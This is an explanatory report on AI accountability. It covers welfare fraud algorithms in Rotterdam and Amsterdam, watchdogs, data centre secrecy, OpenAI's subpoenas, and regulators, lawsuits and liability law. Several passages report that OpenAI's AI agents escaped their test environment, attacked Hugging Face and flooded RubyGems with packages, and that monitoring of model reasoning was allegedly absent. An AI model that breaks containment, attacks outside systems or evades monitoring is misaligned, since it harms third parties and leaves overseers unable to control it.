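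The reporters ran the model on their own computers with two copies of the data, one with everyone marked as a man and the other with everyone marked as a woman. Nothing else differed, so any gap in the scores came from gender. They tested the other inputs the same way and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch, among others. The city's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found fraud in 10 of 100 cases, checking the people the model chose would find it in 15.

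The reporters could not compare error rates between groups, as ProPublica had done, because Rotterdam withheld the results of investigations by group. They could show that the model gave women higher risk scores than otherwise identical men, but not that it was more often wrong about women. The training data also differed from the city's welfare population as a whole. The reporters did learn that the city's code included a check for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, and the city confirmed that it had not used the check. No test of the outputs would have revealed this.

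### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In January 2023 Lighthouse asked Amsterdam for similar material, and the city complied immediately. Amsterdam was building a model called Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation, and had tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. The model used 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. The city had also consulted outside experts and tested for bias.

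The tests brought back the problem that Chouldechova had described. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
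| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The city chose to equalise the second because needless investigations are distressing and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It gave less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made real errors and more weight to such cases among people with Western nationalities, then retrained the model. This almost removed the gap between the two groups on the chosen measure, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and made the model less fair to parents.

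In a pilot from June to August 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned, but in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Some of this could have been chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and its rate for 800 women was 22% higher, the gap would be about three percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of nearly two. But the model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved attention. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

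A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had objected long before the trial. It persuaded the city to drop some inputs, but in March 2022 it called on the city to end the whole experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. None of the four measures addresses that objection, because a model could treat every group equally and still cast suspicion on too many honest people.

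### Comparing companies' promises with their conduct

Public records laws rarely cover private AI companies, so watchdog groups rely on what the companies publish. They save dated copies of safety policies, note each deadline and commitment, and check later releases against them. The Midas Project, one such group, has produced a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes Tyler Johnston as the group's founder and only employee.

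The method works best on promises with deadlines. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish the framework within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and xAI published a final version in August. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 was harder to judge. The company had joined the safety commitments made at the Seoul summit, but it didn't publish a safety report until weeks after the model came out, explaining that the first release was experimental. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its commitments. The answer depends largely on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release.

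Outsiders can do this work with few resources, and anyone can check it. But it cannot show whether a company kept its promises about what it does internally and, like SB 53, it is hardest on companies that make precise promises. State laws that bind companies to their safety frameworks have made the comparisons more useful, since a watchdog can now submit them to a regulator as a formal complaint.

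### Data centres and secrecy agreements

People who live near a data centre can observe some things its owner does not publish, such as noise and exhaust, but they may struggle to find out about a project before construction. Companies looking for sites often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, partly so that competitors and landowners don't learn of their plans. This secrecy is reasonable while a company is comparing sites, but much less so once officials must decide on the project and residents need to know how much water and power it will use.

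The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued in 2021 to stop The Oregonian from obtaining records of Google's water use, which the city treated as a trade secret. The city gave up 13 months later, and the records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of its water. In Tucson, Arizona, county officials signed a nondisclosure agreement over a large development called Project Blue. Reporters found a county memo that named Amazon's cloud business as the intended user, and in August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site.

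In Memphis, Tennessee, residents and campaigners disputed how many gas turbines xAI was running to power its Colossus data centre, near mostly Black neighbourhoods where the air was already polluted. The turbines had no air permits. County officials treated them as temporary equipment that needed none for the first year, while the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal non-profit, argued that federal law required permits from the start. The mayor said only 15 of the 35 turbines were operating. In April 2025 the Center published aerial thermal images that showed 33 giving off heat.

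The images were strong evidence against the official count, though they did not measure pollution or show how long each turbine had been running. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The campaigners had forced the authorities to regulate the site but had not stopped xAI from burning gas there.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Groups that criticise a powerful company can become targets for its lawyers even if it never sues them. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on at least seven non-profits, according to Field. The subpoenas were part of its defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who opposed its plan to become a more conventional for-profit company.

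One recipient was Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a non-profit with three full-time staff. Encode had campaigned for SB 53 and filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Calvin's home while the bill was still before California's legislature. Calvin called it an attempt to intimidate critics and said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it.

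OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that anyone who joins a lawsuit should expect questions. He said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind it. The Decoder reports that he also called using a deputy standard procedure and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Kwon published the subpoena to support his account, and the blogger thezvi, a harsh critic of the company, reproduces it in *OpenAI #15*.

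Several of its nine requests fit Kwon's explanation, including those for any donations from Musk and any contact with him about the lawsuit. The seventh asked for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", whether or not they involved Musk. Kwon said lawyers routinely start with broad requests and then negotiate. That may be normal between two large companies, but a three-person charity has to pay a lawyer before it can negotiate. Thirty hours at $500 an hour would cost $15,000. Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

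The explanation is weaker for the Midas Project, which was not involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI demanded the group's records on OpenAI's restructuring. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about it. Kwon said that the group had formed suddenly and backed Musk's opposition to the plan. The group formed in about March 2024, soon after Musk first sued, but Johnston denied any link and had publicly criticised Musk's AI company. Futurism reports that insurance brokers later refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the dispute. Such demands also give sources a reason to stop writing to watchdogs, since their messages may end up with the company's lawyers.

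Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, agreed that Musk was "out to get us" but warned publicly against making the company "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had filed it too late.

### Who pays for criticism

Kwon's question about funding was legitimate even if the subpoenas were too broad. Investigations and campaigns have few paying customers, so most of these groups depend on donors, some of whom have interests in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led an early investment in Anthropic. The institute grades AI developers on safety and has ranked Anthropic first. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor in Anthropic, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which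 supports many AI safety organisations.

These ties do not make the grades wrong, and Stelling and colleagues also ranked Anthropic's safety framework first. Readers can check a published grade, but it is harder for them to tell whether a donor influenced what a group never investigated. Groups could reduce suspicion by naming their large donors, although donors to a company's critics may fear retaliation. In 2021, the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to report their major donors to the state, partly because it could deter people from giving.

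AI companies are also becoming a source of charitable money. The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI, and that stake makes up most of its wealth of about $130 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports concern that the foundation's board largely overlaps with the company's. Charities that hope for a grant from the foundation have a reason to soften their criticism of OpenAI.

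### What publicity has changed

News stories often get credit for decisions that officials had already made. Rotterdam paused its model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Yet the Pulitzer Center's account of Amsterdam says that Lighthouse's 2023 investigation eventually forced Rotterdam to suspend the model. Lighthouse's work did give the public far more detail about what had gone wrong.

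The prospect of publicity may matter as much as publicity itself. Rutger Groot Wassink, the Amsterdam official who ended the Smart Check pilot in November 2023, later said that he would have struggled to justify a biased algorithm and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. He could end the pilot with one decision, and doing so took nothing from a private company.

In other cases, public attention has met more resistance. Less than two months after ProPublica's story, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep considering COMPAS scores at sentencing, provided they received written warnings about the program's limits. After Tucson's vote, the developer pursued Project Blue outside the city. Fortune reported in May 2026 that construction of a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle had begun in a Michigan farm town weeks after the town voted it down. The developer had sued,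 and the township had settled. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, but The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* notes that California's attorney general obtained safety conditions in return for approving it.

Attention to an algorithm can also distract from bias among the people it was meant to replace. Amsterdam's tests had shown that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on those caseworkers. It promised a report on bias in their decisions but has postponed it several times.

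## How regulators and courts impose consequences

Unlike journalists and campaigners, who can embarrass a company, regulators and courts can make it hand over documents and pay the people it has harmed. Most cases against AI companies so far rely on older laws about consumer protection, defective products and discrimination. The laws written for frontier AI have narrow definitions and, in California, small fines.

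### What regulators can demand and how much they can fine

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53's rules for developers, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Large frontier developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is 0.005%.

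The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California could approach that figure only by proving hundreds of separate violations, and SB 53 does not explain how to count them. For example, a court might find either one violation or ten if a company skips a promised test on ten models.

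| Regulator and law | What it can demand | Maximum penalty | Use against AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general, SB 53 | Documents and answers, by subpoena | $1 million per violation | Received a public complaint about OpenAI in February 2026 |
| California attorney general, Unfair Competition Law | The same | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders | Sued OpenAI in November 2026 |
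| European Commission, AI Act | Documents, information and access to models | 3% of turnover or €15 million; can also restrict or recall a model | Sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| US Federal Trade Commission, consumer protection law | Documents and testimony | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking it | Banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years in 2023 |

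An order to withdraw or delete a model can cost a company more than a fine. A company whose model earned €5 billion a year in the EU would lose about €96 million for every week the model was off the market. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built with improperly obtained data.

Regulators can struggle to collect fines from foreign companies. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that Clearview was still ignoring European regulators. The leading AI developers would find it harder to ignore them because they have offices and paying customers in Europe.

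### A complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's safety framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

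OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model, saying the extra safeguards were necessary only if a high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to work autonomously for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

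To win such a case, the state would first have to prove what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project's reading. But they are usually reluctant to punish a company for breaking a rule with two reasonable meanings. SB 53 does not settle which approach applies to safety frameworks.

The timing of OpenAI's clarification also matters because SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their frameworks. That requirement achieves little if a developer can narrow a promise in its report on the model that would otherwise break it. California's legislators could fix this by making the published framework binding as written until the company formally amends it.

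### California's case against OpenAI

The state used other laws after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In early August, several attorneys general wrote to the company, criticising it for failing to confirm that its isolated testing environment was really isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served an investigative subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

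California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the investigation. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI itself gave investigators the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the rest of the information, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce it.

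The complaint makes two legal claims, and neither depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. For example, OpenAI had promised continuous monitoring but allegedly did not monitor its models' reasoning live in the relevant training and testing environments (Arntz, 2026, *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges*).

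The second claim is public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with something the community shares. Governments have traditionally used it against pollution and blocked roads. California won a nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to opioid marketing. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company's servers harms that company, not the public. The state's answer is that similar agents could reach any computer connected to the internet.

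The size of any penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. Eighty losses of control at $2,500 each would total $200,000. Counting each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face separately would raise the maximum to $44 million. Misleading statements can lead to much larger penalties. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. The claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards may therefore lead to a larger penalty than the claim about the attacks.

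OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The company also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions. These disclosures support OpenAI's objection to unequal treatment, but they do not show that its testing was careful enough.

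Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June over ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state is suing for product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. The state also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. Suing an executive personally is one way around the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. The state still has to connect the harm to what Altman did.

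### The EU's inquiries and the exemption for research

The AI Office began enforcing its rules by asking for information. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests about how the companies contain and test their models. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer, so it can punish obstruction without proving a safety failure.

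Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said publicly only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best defence may be that the act does not cover what happened. The act regulates products, and its main duties depend on a product reaching the market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before that point. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, and some of the models were unreleased. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that experts have not agreed how the AI Office can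 use its powers while a developer is still testing a model.

The Commission has several possible replies:

- It says that developers must assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement. On this view, a failure to assess the dangers of internal testing is itself a breach.
- The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Agents that attack a real company are certainly operating in the real world. However, the act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which hardly describes an escape.
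- The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on sale. It would not protect a later hacking test of a model that customers were already using.

The last reply is the strongest because it follows the exemption's wording, but it applies only to released models. For unreleased models, the wording supports the companies' position. However, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a code of practice that commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, and the Commission could ask whether they did so.

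The Commission has already acknowledged one breach. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a report the AI Act required after its escaped models interacted with RubyGems, a library of reusable code, in May. According to EconoTimes, California alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages there in May and June, and that RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for several days. OpenAI already had a duty to report in May, but the Commission could not issue fines until 2 August.

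Even a successful case may not lead to a useful remedy. Removing a model from the European market does little to stop dangerous tests in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the problem. That would address the cause directly, but the AI Office would need enough technical staff to check the company's work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

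### What a person suing must prove

A regulator decides which cases to bring, but an injured person can sue without its permission. For example, if a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine and a child needs hospital treatment after a parent follows the advice, the family could sue even if the regulator doesn't act.

In a negligence claim, the parent must prove that the developer had a legal duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so, perhaps by ignoring earlier reports of the same error. The parent must also prove that this failure caused the injury and that the law allows compensation for that kind of injury.

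In a product liability claim, the parent must show that the chatbot was defective rather than that the company was careless. It might be defective, for example, because a safer design was practical or because it gave no adequate warning. The parent must still prove that the defect caused damage. Courts in the United States normally require each element to be more likely true than not.

Causation is often the hardest part to prove. The developer may say that the parent ignored the correct dose on the bottle. In the hypothetical hiring case, the biased tool rejected 820 of 1,000 older applicants, and a fair one would have rejected 700, so bias accounts for about 120 of the 820 rejections, or 15%. A rejected applicant could prove that the tool was biased and still be unable to show that they would probably have gotten an interview without the bias. In some American discrimination cases, once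 a group proves a pattern of discrimination, the burden shifts to the employer to prove that it would have rejected a particular person anyway.

### How lawsuits expose documents and how companies keep them secret

In most American lawsuits, the company first asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, discovery usually follows, and each side can demand relevant documents and question the other's witnesses under oath. A claimant who gets this far can therefore expose information even if they eventually lose. Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he had sued too late, but by then sworn testimony from the company's founders and parts of its president's private diary had become public through the case.

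Discovery can also produce data that researchers testing a system from outside cannot collect. In the copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026.

Companies have several ways to keep this evidence from the public:

- **Protective orders** let the other side's lawyers and experts read confidential documents but forbid them to share them. Katyal argues that trade secrecy makes many algorithms resistant even to discovery, and that courts have refused criminal defendants access to the code behind the evidence against them.
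- **Sealing** hides documents that the parties have filed with the court.
- **Settlement** ends the case before a trial, usually on confidential terms.
- **Arbitration clauses** in the terms of service send the dispute to a private decision-maker. One mother told a US Senate hearing in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to use such a clause against her, and that the contract her son accepted at 15 limited the company's liability to $100.
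- **Platform immunity** can end a case before discovery. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from many claims over what other people post. It fits a chatbot badly because the company's own model writes the answers, but a company might still invoke it when the model repeats material from elsewhere.

Some secrecy is justified. The 20 million conversations came from people outside the dispute, and a settlement can spare a grieving family a trial. Florida's law is a reasonable compromise that restricts court orders and private agreements that conceal a public hazard. Under such a rule, a family can keep the settlement amount private, but the company cannot use the settlement to hide a dangerous fault.

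### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots that play characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, as well as the company's founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. She argued that the app was defective and that its makers had been negligent.

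The defendants replied that the app was a service, not a product, and that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. She was also "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

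This distinction lets plaintiffs sue over a chatbot without asking a court to decide which sentences are acceptable. But it will be hard to apply, because if a chatbot encourages a child to keep talking, the encouragement is both a sentence and the result of a design choice.

In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without disclosing the terms. The settlement meant no jury would hear the case, which had been set for trial in November 2026, and no appeals court would review the ruling. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

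### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information about suicide methods.

The most important early evidence came from Adam's father, who found the conversations on his son's phone. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If that is correct, the software had detected the danger, and the failure lay in how OpenAI had designed it to respond.

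In October 2025, the parents amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. They compared versions of the company's published instructions for its models. Earlier instructions required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but a May 2024 version required it to keep the conversation going and give users a space to feel heard. The parents say OpenAI weakened the rules again in February 2025. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release it before a Google announcement.

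These claims differ in strength. Anyone can compare the published instructions, although one can reasonably argue that abruptly ending a conversation can harm someone in distress. The claim about rushed testing depends much more on internal messages and sworn testimony from staff.

OpenAI denied causing the death in its formal answer in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, he had been at risk before he used it, and he had broken the company's terms of use by getting around its safety measures. OpenAI gave the court the full conversations under seal, arguing that the complaint had quoted them selectively. The seal protected the teenager's privacy but also prevented the public from judging whether the quotations were fair.

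Discovery can be painful for the people who sue. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the family for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial and for any videos and photographs of it. A defendant may need to learn what else was happening in someone's life, but requests like these may also discourage other families from suing.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications. He was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

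Workday argued that it was not the employer and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin declined to dismiss the case on that ground. She held that a software company can be an employer's "agent" if the employer has delegated part of its traditional hiring role to it, such as rejecting candidates. The seller of an ordinary spreadsheet would not be an agent, because the employer decides how to sort the names. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software did more than a spreadsheet does.

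The ruling could stop the two companies in the hypothetical hiring case from simply blaming each other, since both might be liable. But the supermarket chose its own cut-off score, so the developer would argue that its software had only supplied a number, much as a spreadsheet does. A court would need to find out how much of the screening the software did and how much the supermarket did.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people aged 40 or over can choose to join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin wrote that the group's potential size was no reason to deny people notice of the case. She did not decide whether the software discriminated, and she could still break up the group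 if applicants' experiences differed too much.

Private cases like this have become more important because the federal government has cut back its own enforcement. Mobley's age claim relies on disparate impact, a legal theory under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritising such cases, and the federal employment discrimination agency then closed most of its own. Outside statisticians may now see an employer's records only if a private claimant gets as far as discovery.

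### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European courts generally offer much less discovery than American ones, a gap that the EU's new Product Liability Directive partly fills. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, which resolves a question for Europe that the Garcia settlement left open in the United States.

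The parent in the medicine example would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and caused the injury, but not that the developer was careless. If the parent presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The developer may also have to compile a new document from data it already has, such as a count of similar errors.

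The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. For complex products, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption that applies when a company withholds evidence matters most for accountability, because the company may lose the case for not disclosing its test results.

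The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face therefore could not use it to recover the cost of an intrusion. It does not cover discrimination either, so the rejected job applicants could not claim under it. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have eased the burden of proof in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025 after member states and Parliament failed to agree.

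Gori told Soares that manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will, and asked whether it should be enough for an AI developer whose model escapes to say it did not want that to happen. Courts would do better to examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

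### Strict liability, reasonable care and defences for compliance

Lawyers and legislators disagree about how careful a company must have been to escape liability. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm it caused even if it had been careful, while a duty of care would make it pay only if it had taken fewer precautions than a reasonable company would have. A compliance defence would protect a company that had followed specified rules.

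The case for strict liability is that developers know the most about the dangers of their systems. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on better containment and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. The spending is worthwhile because it reduces expected losses by $3 million. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to spend the money, since it must pay for every accident. If it had to pay only when it was negligent, it might not bother with a technique so new that no court would blame it for leaving it out. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes a broader version of this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

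However, strict liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has a financial reason to worry about only a tenth of the harm. Weil would require insurance and allow punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers' safeguards, but they have little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened.

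Strict liability could also make developers pay for crimes that their users commit, and discourage small companies from releasing useful models. A duty of care avoids some of this by requiring only reasonable care. Its weakness is that the industry's usual practice tends to influence what counts as reasonable. Courts can depart from that practice, as an American appeals court did in 1932 after two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs then carried radios that could receive weather warnings, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an available precaution. Similar reasoning would count against OpenAI's argument that every major laboratory has had the same problem.

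Companies want compliance defences because these defences make the law more predictable. It is fair to give some credit in court to a developer that passes a demanding test set by an independent body. Giving the same protection for following a safety framework under SB 53 would be much less fair, because the company would be writing the conditions of its own immunity. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. The EU directive similarly counts a breach of safety rules against a company but does not treat compliance as proof that a product was safe.

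Bills in the US Congress divide along the same lines:

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, from Senators Durbin and Hawley (2025) | Treat AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue developers, in some cases without proving carelessness | Courts would have to decide what makes a general-purpose model defective |
| RISE Act, from Senator Lummis (2025) | Protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if they publish key documents about the model | Injured patients might have a claim only against the doctor |
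| Senate "duty of care" proposal (2026) | Require companies to show that they took reasonable steps to prevent harm, and let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence | Depends on how willing the government is to ask |

The duty-of-care proposal, which Merken and Scarcella described in September, would let an official check a company's precautions before anyone had been hurt, which a lawsuit for damages normally cannot do. The AI LEAD Act would give injured people more control, since they would not have to wait for an official to act. A law could combine the two ideas and so depend less on either the government's priorities or a family's willingness to sue. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.
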